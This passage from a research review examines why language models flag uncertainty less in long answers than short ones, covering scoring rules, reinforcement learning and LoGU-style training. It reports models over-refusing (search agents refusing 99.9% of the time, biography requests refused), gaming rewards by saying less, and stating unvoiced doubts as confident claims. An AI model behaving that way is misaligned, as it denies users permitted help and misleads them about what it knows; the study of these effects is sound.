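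If readers accept hedges on 10% of known facts, these figures rise to 53% and 36%. The same method predicts that the linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B would catch 58% of invented items at that false-alarm rate, and it caught 59%. But the UNCLE estimates are still approximate, because unknown facts are not the same as false claims and part of the signal comes from obscurity.

By this estimate, unstated doubt could account for up to about half of the missing hedges, if the number of needless hedges is kept tolerable. The rest would include errors the model makes with full confidence, such as the misprinted birth year, and doubts too faint to distinguish from ordinary variation.

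Unvoiced doubt explains much less of the difference between the formats. Llama-3-8B also hedged only about 2% of its unknown facts in short answers, so it left most of its doubt unstated there too. Long answers might have fewer hedges because the internal signal of doubt is weaker or because the model is less likely to act on it. Researchers could test this by running a detector on a model as it answers UNCLE's paired questions and comparing the readings for the same fact. If the readings were equally high in both formats but hedges were rarer in the long answers, the long format would be making the model less likely to voice its doubt.

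## What in training and scoring discourages doubt in long answers?

Most scoring methods reward guessing in both short and long answers, which helps explain why models rarely hedge in either. When researchers penalize false claims, models learn to say "I don't know" in short answers, but in long ones they seem to leave out doubtful facts instead. Models may also express less doubt in long answers because few long training examples admit ignorance. There is less evidence that human raters dislike hedges, and nobody seems to have tested whether the conventions of biography discourage hedging.

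### Scores that make guessing pay

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students taking an exam. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, a student who is 10% sure of an answer gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and risks nothing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined grade this way. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates each answer from 1 to 10, and the instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

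Like Wei and colleagues' alternative score for SimpleQA, their proposal penalizes errors, but it ties the penalty to a chosen confidence level *t*: a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that has a probability *p* of being right then earns, on average,

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. A penalty of 3 points, for example, makes answering worthwhile above 75% confidence.

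*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up in *Nature*, shows how the choice of score can favor a less honest system. Four models answered each SimpleQA question twice and declined if they judged that their two answers disagreed. This check reduced errors but also lowered the share of right answers for all four. GPT-5's share fell from 49% to 42%, so the check would lower its score on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy. With a one-point penalty for errors, the check raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28 and improved the other three models' scores too.

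The researchers also tried stating the penalty in the question. The models declined more often when the stated penalty was higher, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

These results show which systems a score favors, but they don't measure how much the pursuit of high scores has changed any model's behavior. The pressure to score well doesn't always prevent models from declining to answer, since gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half of SimpleQA's questions. Developers also have to choose how many points to deduct for an error, and rankings depend heavily on that choice. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) rescored Wei and colleagues' SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024. GPT-4o came second on accuracy but sixth with a one-point penalty for errors,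 behind Claude 3 Haiku, which had attempted only a quarter of the questions. Ravikumar limits the proposal to tests with discrete answers and calls the scoring of long answers an open problem.

### The same argument applied to a passage

Kalai and colleagues mostly discuss single questions. They note that their theory can cover a biography if one falsehood makes the whole text an error, but that counting the errors would be more natural. They don't work out what each scoring method would reward, so the extension that follows is not theirs.

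Suppose a model is 99% sure of the minor painter's nationality, 97% sure of her profession, 80% sure that she studied in Paris, 40% sure of her birth year and 20% sure of her teacher's name. The best biography depends on the scoring rule:

| Scoring rule | When adding a claim pays | Best biography |
|---|---|---|
| One point for each true claim | Always | All five claims |
| Share of claims that are true | When the claim is likelier to be true than the average claim already there | Her nationality alone |
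| One point if every claim is true, otherwise zero | Only if the claim is certain | Her nationality alone |
| One point for each true claim, minus three for each false one | Above 75% confidence | Nationality, profession and Paris |

The all-or-nothing rule is especially hard on long texts. If a passage contains twenty independent claims and the model is 90% sure of each, the chance that all are true is $0.9^{20}$, about 12%. With five claims, it is 59%.

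The LongFact score, which combines the share of true claims with a target number *K* of true claims, can reward guesses that are probably wrong. If a text has *N* claims, *S* of them true, its score is 2*S*/(*N* + *K*) as long as *S* is no more than *K*. While *S* is below *K*, adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being true is more than half the current score. A painter's biography that scores 70% therefore gains, on average, from any added claim that is more than 35% likely to be true, so guessing the birth year can help even when the guess is probably wrong.

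None of these rules rewards a hedge more than an omission, because neither adds a claim. To avoid an error in a short answer, the model has to decline to answer, but in a long one it can leave out the doubtful claim without telling the reader.

Rewarding models for expressing doubt can make them do it too often. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes training search agents, models that look things up before answering, with a fixed reward for refusing. When training started from scratch, a reward of 0.05 led the agents to refuse 99.9% of the time, probably because an untrained agent seldom succeeds and so earns more by refusing than by trying. Similarly, a bonus for each hedge in a biography could produce a page of doubts about trivia, unless the test fixes the list of facts in advance, as UNCLE does.

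### What models learn when false claims cost them

Several groups have used scores like these in reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Their results mostly fit the argument above.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that rewarding only factual accuracy made answers much shorter and less detailed. When they also rewarded the number of true claims, a model could make up for missing details by adding easier claims. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were "not readily available", and then wrote a long series of correct facts about immigration law.

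Their final reward has three parts. If an answer makes *T* claims and *F* of them are true, it earns

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu J,$$

where *J* is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise, and λ and μ set the weight of each part. Training with this reward cut the share of false claims by an average of 23.1 percentage points on six tests of long answers, while the number of true claims rose by 23%. A hedge changes neither *F* nor *T*, so it can earn something only by winning over the judge.

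Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) compare the two formats more directly in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. They trained two Qwen3 models with a reward of 1 if a larger model found no contradiction between the answer and web pages, and 0 if it found any. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained 8-billion-parameter model gave 44.4% fewer wrong answers, largely because it said "I don't know" more often. In its long answers, the share of false claims fell by 39.3%, and the number of true claims stayed nearly the same.

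So the model learned from the same reward to decline short questions and, apparently, to leave false claims out of long answers. The contrast is less clear-cut because the short prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain, which the researchers describe only for short questions. Some of the missing false claims may also have become hedges, which a count of claims doesn't show.

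The long answers also didn't shrink to a single safe sentence, even though the all-or-nothing rule would seem to favor that. Training penalized the model for drifting too far from its original version, which probably preserved much of its usual style. The grader also penalized only contradictions it could find in the web pages, so an obscure false claim could go unpenalized.

### Where the examples of admitted ignorance are

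Before reinforcement learning, developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a model treats unfamiliar questions the way its examples treated questions it couldn't answer. They fine-tuned three copies of Llama 2 7B on trivia questions:

- The first copy saw the correct answer to every question, including those the model didn't know. As test questions became less familiar, it gave more and more wrong answers.
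- The second saw "I don't know" on the unfamiliar questions. It increasingly said "I don't know" as test questions became less familiar.
- The third saw "I don't know" just as often, but on randomly chosen questions. How often it declined did not depend on how familiar the question was.

The third copy shows that examples of "I don't know" have to be responses to questions the model can't answer, however many examples there are.

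If the same holds for long text, a model trained on full, confident biographies of people it has little information about will learn to write such biographies of other unfamiliar people. Better training examples are harder to write for long text than for short answers. In a trivia set, a researcher can replace every unfamiliar answer with "I don't know." A biography needs an answer that keeps what the model has learned and treats the rest differently, and Kang and colleagues note that such answers can be expensive to collect.

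They therefore used reinforcement learning for biographies and plot summaries, with two points for each true claim and minus three for each false one. Under that rule, a claim raises the expected score only if it is more than 60% likely to be true. Checking every claim during training would have been slow, so they used a reward model, a program trained to predict the score. The best version raised the share of true claims from 47% to 64% in biographies and from 45% to 80% in plot summaries.

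In one published example, a vaguer answer replaced the errors. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, the ordinary fine-tuned model invented a yellow dog and a boy named Jimmy. The model trained on rewards described the show only as a series of short films with puppets, and didn't say that it was unsure of the plot.

There seems to be no published count of how many training examples admit ignorance in long text and how many do so in short answers. Some research datasets suggest that short answers are more common. *Abstain-R1* (2026), for example, trains a small model on roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. For each unanswerable question, the example answer is a refusal followed by an explanation of what is missing. This teaches a model to decline a whole question, but not to write nine facts about a painter and admit that it doesn't know the tenth. Companies may train their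 commercial models on many examples of the second kind, but this is hard to check because they rarely publish their training data.

### Whether raters prefer confidence

Developers also train models on raters' preferences between pairs of answers, which makes the models more likely to write answers like the preferred ones. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn the same bias. The paper cites earlier work for this claim and presents no new measurements of raters or reward models.

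Such a bias would plausibly do more damage in long answers, because a rater can look up one birth year in a minute but needs far longer to check the thirty claims in a biography. An unchecked wrong date looks like useful detail, while "I am not sure when she was born" is an obvious gap. Researchers could test this by showing raters pairs of biographies that differ in one sentence, where one gives a wrong date and the other admits uncertainty, and then repeating the test with only those sentences as short answers. If this explanation is right, raters should prefer the wrong date more often in the biographies than in the short answers.

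*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence against the idea that preference training generally suppresses doubt. It combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively. Some have no known answer, and others rest on a false premise or lack a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight in a question about its medicine. A model passes if it declines, expresses uncertainty or points out the problem. The researchers tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Fine-tuning on examples and then direct preference optimization, a form of preference training, mostly raised its score. The main exception was questions with missing context, where the score fell sharply during fine-tuning on examples.

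Raters may also favor longer answers, which would push a model to include details it has barely learned. But preference training can shorten answers when researchers build preference pairs by factual accuracy, because the more accurate answer is often the shorter one. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues paired only answers of similar length so that the model wouldn't simply learn to write less.

### Training to reason

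Tülu 3 got worse at declining to answer in its last training stage, which used reinforcement learning on math problems and on instructions that a program can check. This fits the argument about scoring, because such rewards usually give credit for the right result and none for an honest "I can't tell".

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained to reason at length before answering with the ordinary models they came from. The reasoning versions, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, were 24% worse on average at declining to answer, even on math and science questions. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer, it solved more problems, but its ability to decline stayed the same or got worse. Both models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. The researchers suspect that the reward favors confident answers, but they didn't test that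 explanation.

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) later found the same weakness in more models. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, they compared reasoning and ordinary versions in six model families, using AbstentionBench and math problems with a missing number. The ordinary versions were better at declining than at answering, and the reasoning versions were worse. On questions they should have declined, the reasoning models detected that something was missing within about the first quarter of their reasoning, but kept going.

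The researchers then changed the reward so that it scored the final answer and also penalized reasoning that continued after the model had worked out whether it had enough information. Across several small models, this improved declining by 14.7% on average, shortened reasoning by 44% and preserved the ability to answer. Reasoning therefore doesn't have to make a model worse at declining, and much depends on what the reward measures.

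These tests use short tasks, and a question with a missing number differs from one whose answer the model never learned. The evidence for long answers is less direct. On six tests of long-form accuracy, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's rate of false claims was 10 percentage points higher than that of DeepSeek-V3, a comparable model not trained to reason. QwQ-32B's rate was 13 points higher than Qwen-2.5-32B's. Reasoning training thus seems to have hurt both short and long answers, so it poorly explains the difference between them.

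### Many small decisions in a confident genre

A model decides only once whether to answer a short question or decline, but a biography with thirty claims involves dozens of such decisions, many of them in the middle of a sentence. Once the model has written "She was born in", only a place or a date will complete the sentence naturally, so it would have had to start the sentence differently to hedge.

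Kalai and colleagues are skeptical of explanations that blame hallucinations on awkward sentence openings. They note that people also produce one word at a time, and their analysis predicts errors in any model that learns to imitate a body of text, whatever order it writes in. Sentence openings may still make hedges rarer in long answers, a possibility their analysis doesn't address. But planning ahead is evidently not enough to fix the problem, since the reasoning models in AbstentionBench expressed uncertainty before they wrote a definite answer.

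Genre may matter too. Published biographies are full of dates and places, and biographers usually look up a missing fact or write around it. A model can learn from thousands of biographies that a birth date belongs near the beginning, even if it has hardly seen the date for a particular painter. Kalai and colleagues analyzed pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the model to give false dates for at least 20% of birthdays before any later training. Removing errors from the text and adding examples of "I don't know" wouldn't solve this. The result helps explain why models invent dates, but it applies equally to direct questions about a birthday, so it doesn't explain why models hedge less in long answers.

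Kang and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of genre. They observed that when subjects were more obscure, their ordinary fine-tuned model still gave about the same amount of detail but made more errors. They illustrated this with only a few plot summaries and didn't compare genres.

UNCLE's results suggest that genre can't have a large effect. Even if it caused the whole difference between Llama-3-8B's short and long answers, it would account for only about one missing hedge per hundred unknown facts.

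Researchers could separate the effect of genre from that of the number of decisions by asking for the same facts in a polished biography and in a historian's working notes, with one, five or twenty facts in each. If genre matters, the notes should contain more hedges than the biography at every length. If the number of decisions matters, the share of unknown facts that the model hedges should fall in both as the number of facts grows.

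## Does teaching a model to decline short questions change its long answers?

Training a model on short questions makes it hedge slightly more in its long answers, but far less than training on long answers does. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on short questions alone, it flagged 13% of the facts it didn't know in its long answers on UNCLE, up from 1%. Training on long answers raised this to 41%. A later study reports that caution learned on short questions carried over to biographies, but its models were also trained on long answers.

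Developers would benefit if training a model to decline short questions also taught it to admit ignorance in long answers, because short training examples that admit ignorance take much less work to write than long ones.

### Ten examples in the prompt

Yang and colleagues first tried to change the models' behavior through the prompt alone. In their basic prompt, they told the model to express uncertainty about anything it was unsure of. In a second version, they added ten handwritten questions with answers that express uncertainty.

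On short questions, the ten examples raised Llama-3-8B's unknown-to-uncertain rate from 2.4% to 86.2% but lowered its known-to-correct rate from 89.2% to 23.4%. The model now hedged on about four in five questions, whether or not it knew the answer. In long answers, the same change raised the unknown-to-uncertain rate only from 1.1% to 12.5% and lowered the known-to-correct rate from 81.6% to 75.8%.

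The effect on Mistral-7B was more moderate. On short questions, the share of unknown facts it flagged as uncertain rose from 3.5% to 58.1%, and it still stated 67.5% of its known facts correctly. In long answers, it flagged only 7.0% of its unknown facts. The two models differed greatly on short questions, but neither hedged much in long answers.

A third prompt included a confident answer and an uncertain one for each example, to teach the model when to hedge. This made Llama-3-8B even more cautious in its short answers: it flagged 92.1% of the facts it didn't know but correctly stated only 13.9% of those it did. A fourth method had the model write a draft and then revise its doubtful claims, but the published figures for Llama-3-8B are inconsistent with each other.

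### Training on short answers, long answers or both

The researchers then trained three versions of each model, using fine-tuning on example answers followed by direct preference optimization. They trained the first version only on short questions, the second only on long answers built with the method from *LoGU*, and the third on a mixture of 30% short and 70% long examples. The training sets were the same size, and none of the examples came from UNCLE.

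The table converts Llama-3-8B's results into counts per 1,000 facts. The published rates imply about 616 known and 384 unknown facts under every approach shown, so the same facts apparently counted as known before and after training.

| Approach | Short: known, stated correctly | Short: known, hedged | Short: unknown, hedged | Long: known, stated correctly | Long: known, hedged | Long: unknown, hedged |
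|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 549 | 13 | 9 | 503 | 6 | 4 |
| Ten examples in the prompt | 144 | 470 | 331 | 467 | 27 | 48 |
| Trained on short questions | 490 | 89 | 148 | 454 | 55 | 51 |
| Trained on the mixture | 489 | 90 | 146 | 405 | 103 | 131 |
| Trained on long answers | 376 | 224 | 274 | 355 | 106 | 156 |

Training the model to decline short questions worked fairly well on short questions. It flagged 148 unknown facts (38.6%), up from 9, but stated 59 fewer known facts. In long answers, it flagged 51 unknown facts (13.4%) and 55 known ones. Without training, putting ten examples in the prompt led the model to flag about as many unknown facts in long answers (48) and fewer known ones (27).

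Training on long answers changed both the short and the long answers. The model flagged 71.3% of its unknown facts in short answers and 40.7% in long ones. But it also stated 173 fewer known facts in short answers and 148 fewer in long ones than it had with the basic prompt.

Yang and colleagues conclude that training on long answers helps with short ones "but not vice versa". They suggest that a model trained to handle several doubts in one passage can easily handle a single question. "Not vice versa" is too strong in one respect, because training on short answers did multiply the hedges in long ones. The bigger problem is that those hedges were poorly placed.

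If the model's doubts about known and unknown facts follow bell curves of equal width, the hedges in the table correspond to roughly these AUROCs (0.5 is guessing):

| Llama-3-8B | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on short questions | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Trained on long answers | 0.74 | 0.69 |

On short questions, the version trained on short questions and the version trained on long answers distinguished known from unknown facts about equally well, and training on long answers mainly made the model more likely to hedge. In long answers, the version trained on short questions did little better than chance at distinguishing known from unknown facts.

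This may be because the model had learned to refuse whole requests. UNCLE's long requests list about five facts each, and a refusal leaves all of them uncertain, including those the model knows. Refusing about one request in ten would account for all 106 of its hedges per 1,000 facts. The published scores don't separate refusals from hedges on single facts, so this is a guess.

### What the mixture taught

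For long answers, the mixture arguably produced the best version of Llama-3-8B. Compared with the version trained only on long answers, it flagged 25 fewer unknown facts per 1,000 but stated 50 more known ones correctly. It also got wrong or left out fewer facts, about 318 compared with 358.

The two trained versions also differed in how they handled the known facts they stopped stating. After training on the mixture, the model stated 98 fewer known facts in long answers than with the basic prompt, and it hedged on nearly all of them. After training on long answers alone, it stated 148 fewer. It hedged on about 100 of those and got the rest wrong or left them out.

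Mistral-7B's results, in percentages, are stranger:

| Approach | Unknown-to-uncertain, short | Unknown-to-uncertain, long | Known-to-correct, short | Known-to-correct, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 3.5 | 2.2 | 89.7 | 78.9 |
| Trained on short questions | 45.8 | 10.8 | 77.0 | 79.5 |
| Trained on the mixture | 28.1 | 43.1 | 81.9 | 61.2 |
| Trained on long answers | 58.1 | 37.8 | 62.7 | 62.2 |

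According to Yang and colleagues, a model trained on the mixture performs between the other two versions in both formats. But of the three trained versions of Mistral-7B, the mixed one flagged the most unknown facts in long answers and the fewest in short ones.

The results fit better with separate hedging habits for short and long answers than with one general habit, which should have risen or fallen in both formats together. A model trained on both formats would learn a habit for each, while a model trained only on long examples would apply its long-answer habit to short questions. Llama-3-8B fits this pattern too. It flagged about 38% of its unknown facts in short answers whether short examples made up all of its training or only 30%, and 71% when its training included none.

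The researchers also varied the share of long examples from 10% to 90%. As the share rose, short answers consistently got worse, while long answers improved at first and then got worse. The researchers chose 70% as a compromise.

The most important row here in Mistral-7B's table, for long answers after training on short questions, is inconsistent with the others. Its figures imply that the model knew 53% of the facts, whereas every other row implies about 58%. If the error is in the known-to-correct rate, the correct rate would be about 73%. Training on short questions would then have reduced the share of known facts that Mistral-7B got right in long answers, as it did for Llama-3-8B.

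### A study in which caution seemed to carry over

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They trained two open models, Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B, on trivia, math problems and requests for long answers. A quarter of the math problems had no solution. For a short question, the model earned:

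- 1 point for the correct answer
- 0.1 points for declining
- 0 points for a wrong answer
- −0.2 points if the program that scored it could not find an answer

Under these rules, declining is the better choice only when the model has less than a 10% chance of being right. Before training, Qwen3-4B answered only 2.7% of SimpleQA questions correctly, so its chance was below 10% on most of them.

For a long answer, the reward was

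$$\text{reward} = C - 0.2\,F - 0.2\,D,$$

where *C* is 1 if every claim is supported and 0 otherwise, *F* is 1 for faults such as garbled text, and *D* rises from 0 for a rich answer to 1 for a bare one. Some long requests came with a reference document. Others were open-ended versions of trivia questions that MiMo had answered correctly in some attempts but not all.

The researchers trained one version with rewards for the final answer alone. In another, the model also summarized its reasoning, and the judge checked the summary. Here are Qwen3-4B's results, in percentages except for the number of claims:

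| Qwen3-4B | SimpleQA: right | SimpleQA: wrong | Claims per biography | Biography claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.7 | 70.6 | 16.6 | 28.7 |
| Final answer scored | 0.7 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 52.2 |
| Reasoning summary scored too | 1.8 | 13.0 | 8.0 | 75.7 |

The first trained version of the model gave 20 fewer right answers and 656 fewer wrong ones per 1,000 SimpleQA questions than before training.

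The biographies, written from 100 of FActScore's prompts, also contained far fewer false claims after training. Before training, the average biography had about 5 true claims and 12 false ones. The version with the reasoning summary averaged about 6 true and 2 false, and the other version averaged about 3 true and 2 or 3 false.

People who read the responses found that the trained Qwen3-4B models refused about 30% of the biography requests and MiMo refused about 20%. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that caution learned from short questions had spread to long answers.

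Refusals also affect the share of responses counted as entirely correct, because a refusal with no claims counted as correct. That share rose from 5% to about 44% in both trained versions of Qwen3-4B, but if 30 of every 100 responses were such refusals, only about 14 of the remaining 70 were error-free biographies. For MiMo, the reported refusal rate was 20%, yet only 10.0% of one trained version's responses counted as correct. Perhaps some refusals contained false claims, or the 20% describes the other version.

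### Refusing a biography or doubting a date

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because UNCLE counts hedges on single facts, while the 30% in the later study refers to refusals of whole requests. A model that refuses to write about the minor painter makes one decision at the start, much as it does when it declines to give her birth year. To hedge the year in the middle of a biography, it has to pick out one doubtful fact among several that it knows. Practice on short questions could plausibly teach a model to refuse whole requests without teaching it to hedge single facts.

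Wang and colleagues also didn't isolate the effect of short questions, because they trained their models on long answers at the same time. The models could have learned to refuse from the long-answer reward alone. Wang and colleagues instructed their judge to count a response as fully supported if every sentence either had support or, like a disclaimer, needed none. A plain refusal could therefore earn 1 point, minus at most 0.2 for being uninformative, while a biography with one false claim could earn at most zero.

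Several of the same researchers dropped the short-question reward in a follow-up, *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), and trained Qwen3-4B only on requests for longer answers. Their strictest reward gave the model a point only if its answer contained no unsupported claims. With this reward, biographies written without a reference text shrank from about 15 factual sentences to about 8, but more than 99% still contained at least one unsupported claim.

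This could mean that the earlier refusals depended on the short-question reward. But the follow-up also penalized answers that were too short to judge, which would have discouraged refusals regardless of what the model had learned elsewhere. Wang and colleagues added that penalty after another model's answers shrank sharply within a few training steps. They think this happened because saying less was the safest way to avoid errors.

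### Other tests of carry-over

In the reproduction study *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues tested two methods that reward a model on short questions and give it credit for declining. They applied both methods to Llama-3.1-8B and then asked it for about 490 biographies.

| Llama-3.1-8B | SimpleQA questions declined (%) | Claims per biography | Supported claims per biography |
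|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.2 | 27.6 | 12.0 |
| KnowRL | 82.2 | 29.8 | 11.3 |
| FAITH | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

KnowRL gives a model 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. This hardly changed how often the model declined short questions, so there was little new caution to carry over to long answers. Its biographies got slightly longer and less accurate. FAITH rewards appropriate refusals, but its training examples had very short answers. The model learned to reply in a word or a sentence even when someone asked for a biography, and its doubt did not carry over.

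Even without this training, Llama-3.1-8B declined four out of five SimpleQA questions (first row of the table), yet it wrote biographies with about 28 claims, more than half of which an automatic checker judged unsupported. This isn't a paired comparison, because SimpleQA's questions are very hard and cover different facts. The checker was also too strict. When both human auditors agreed on a claim, they confirmed only 65% of the checker's rejections. Still, a model can evidently be very cautious with short questions and write freely in long answers.

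Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once and on a smaller budget than its inventors used, so their results are better evidence of how these methods can fail than of how well they can work.

Training on short questions sometimes carries over to other tasks. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, used 2,000 short questions from PopQA to teach models to attach a confidence score to every sentence. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well these scores matched the consistency of the model's repeated answers. Qwen3-8B's average on this measure rose from 0.54 to 0.83 across ten datasets, and the gains extended to math problems with long worked solutions.

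The training method mattered a lot. Ordinary reinforcement learning on PopQA raised Qwen3-8B's score on PopQA from 0.53 to 0.75 but lowered its average over the ten datasets to 0.51. The method that worked gave extra weight to good answers when the model had also predicted how well its scores would match. The models had learned the score format in earlier fine-tuning, which may also have helped. The datasets contain questions and reasoning problems, so the result doesn't show that a model writing a biography would hedge the dates it is unsure of.

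### From long answers to short ones

More studies support carry-over in the opposite direction, from long answers to short ones. Chen and colleagues trained on real user requests instead of trivia questions, and rewarded a response only if it did not contradict web pages. Before training, their Qwen3-8B rarely declined PopQA questions, even when allowed to. Afterward it declined 55.2% of them, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the researchers made it guess, it got as many right as before, so training had not erased its knowledge.

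Chen and colleagues write that the trained models also acknowledged uncertainty explicitly in long answers, but they count such admissions only for short questions.

*LoVeC* (2025) describes training Llama-3-8B to put a confidence score after each sentence of a long passage. The training partly carried over to short trivia questions, where the best version reached an AUROC of 0.712, compared with 0.500 for the untrained model's stated confidence. A method trained directly on trivia reached 0.859, but it used about 30 times as many examples.

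Training on long answers can also make a model less cautious with short questions. Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which favors true claims and gives no credit for hedges. The share of SimpleQA questions the model declined fell from 81.2% to 41.4%, although it declined more often on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The effect may depend as much on what the reward favors as on the length of the answers.

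### When nobody asks for "I don't know"

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues tested whether a model would still decline without being told to. Half of the training prompts told it to say "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable. When they removed this instruction from every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero.

That is surprising, because half of the model's training had looked just like the test. Reinforcement learning may explain it, since it strengthens only behavior that the model sometimes tries, and the model may never have declined without the instruction. Adding example answers that decline without the instruction might fix this, but the researchers didn't report trying it.

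If the biography prompts included the instruction, the model may stop refusing to write biographies when an ordinary user leaves it out. If they didn't, the refusals probably came from the long-answer reward, because the caution the model learned on unanswerable questions disappeared without the instruction.

Wang and colleagues advise developers to put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text a chatbot receives before the user's message. This precaution is easy to take, but UNCLE's results with the basic prompt show that an instruction alone does little to improve long answers. UNCLE's trained models received the same instruction, so we don't know how many of their hedges would remain without it.

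## Should a long answer flag an uncertain claim or leave it out?

A long answer should flag uncertain facts that the reader asked for or would expect to find, and leave out uncertain details the reader wouldn't miss. This is mostly a judgment about what readers need, because researchers have focused on counting false claims and have done little to test what readers understand. Flagging and omission both remove many false claims, and the best-known method for teaching models to flag also teaches them to leave a lot out.

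### One biography, two remedies

Suppose a model's first draft about the minor painter reads:

> She was a Norwegian painter, born in Bergen in 1868. She studied in Paris under Léon Bonnat and exhibited at the Salon in 1892.

The model has good grounds for her nationality, Bergen and Paris, but it is guessing the rest. With flags, the paragraph becomes:

> She was a Norwegian painter, born in Bergen, though I am not sure when. She studied in Paris, but I do not know who taught her there or whether she exhibited at the Salon.

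With omissions, it becomes:

> She was a Norwegian painter, born in Bergen, who studied in Paris.

Neither version contains a false claim. Someone writing a museum label would learn from the flagged version that they need to look up her birth year. If they read the shorter version, they might notice that the year is missing, since biographies usually give one, but they couldn't tell why.

The flag about the Salon is less useful because it repeats a detail the model made up. The reader had no reason to wonder about the exhibition before reading the flag. Flags work better for facts that readers expect in any biography, such as when and where someone was born, than for invented details.

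### How LoGU teaches a model to flag

Yang and colleagues developed LoGU to teach models to admit ignorance within a long answer. They used it on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and it turns each model's own mistakes into training examples:

1. The model answers a request, such as one for a biography.
2. GPT-4o splits the answer into atomic claims and checks them against Wikipedia or Google results.
3. GPT-4o rewrites some of the false claims as admissions of ignorance and leaves the true ones alone. "She was born in 1868" becomes "I am not sure when she was born."
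4. GPT-4o joins the claims into a flowing text again.
5. The researchers fine-tune the model on these corrected answers, which teaches it to hedge.
6. They also create a bad version of each answer, which hedges true claims and keeps false ones. Using direct preference optimization, they train the model to prefer the corrected answer to the original and the original to the bad version. This teaches it where to hedge.

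In step 3, the researchers limited hedges to a fifth of the claims, because too many would make the text hard to read. If an answer has *s* true claims and the chosen share of hedges is α, GPT-4o hedges at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,s$$

false claims, and the corrected answer leaves out the others. Mistral-7B's original biographies averaged 17.7 true claims and 27.9 false ones. With α at 0.2, about 4 of the false claims would become hedges and the other 23 or 24 would disappear.

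Training changed Mistral-7B's biographies in a similar way:

| Mistral-7B, claims per biography | True | False | Hedged | True share of firm claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.7 | 27.9 | – | 38.8 |
| After fine-tuning | 13.6 | 11.4 | 3.8 | 54.5 |
| After preference training | 12.3 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 65.4 |

The average biography lost 21 false claims but gained only 6 hedges, so at least 15 of the false claims disappeared without a hedge to replace them. It also lost about 5 true claims, or one for every four false ones.

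That is a good trade for a model whose biographies were mostly false. On LongFact, where 86% of Mistral-7B's claims were already true, the average answer lost 6.6 true claims and only 2.5 false ones. The hedges were also justified less often on LongFact (54.6%, by the researchers' measure) than in biographies (80.7%).

Yang and colleagues also tried adding flags after the model had written its answer. They used Farquhar and colleagues' semantic entropy method to find the least certain tenth of claims, and GPT-4 rewrote those as hedges. In biographies, 83.1% of these hedges were justified, slightly more than with LoGU. Accuracy among firm claims rose only to 41.7%, but hedging a tenth of the claims could hardly have raised it above 43%. LoGU's large advantage in accuracy on biographies therefore came from removing many more claims, not from better choices about which to hedge. On LongFact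 and a third set of requests, LoGU's hedges were justified more often than those added afterward.

### What counts as a justified hedge

Yang and colleagues count "I am not sure when she was born" as justified if the model gets the short question "When was she born?" wrong. This assumes that the model draws on the same knowledge in long and short answers. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues cast doubt on that assumption when they found that most of the models they tested got about a quarter of the facts right in only one of the two formats.

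LoGU's training and its test treat a fact differently when the model gets it wrong in a long answer but right when asked directly. If the fact is the birth year in a painter's biography, the training data may teach the model to hedge it, because the claim in the biography was false. The test then counts the hedge as a mistake, because the model can answer the short question. The correct year would be best for the reader, but LoGU has no step that asks the short question and puts the answer into the biography.

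### When a flag misleads

Some hedges state that information doesn't exist when they should state that the model doesn't know it. The sample wordings that Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o include "There is no information about". If an encyclopedia gives a painter's birth year as 1871, "There is no information about her birth date" is false and could stop a reader from looking the date up.

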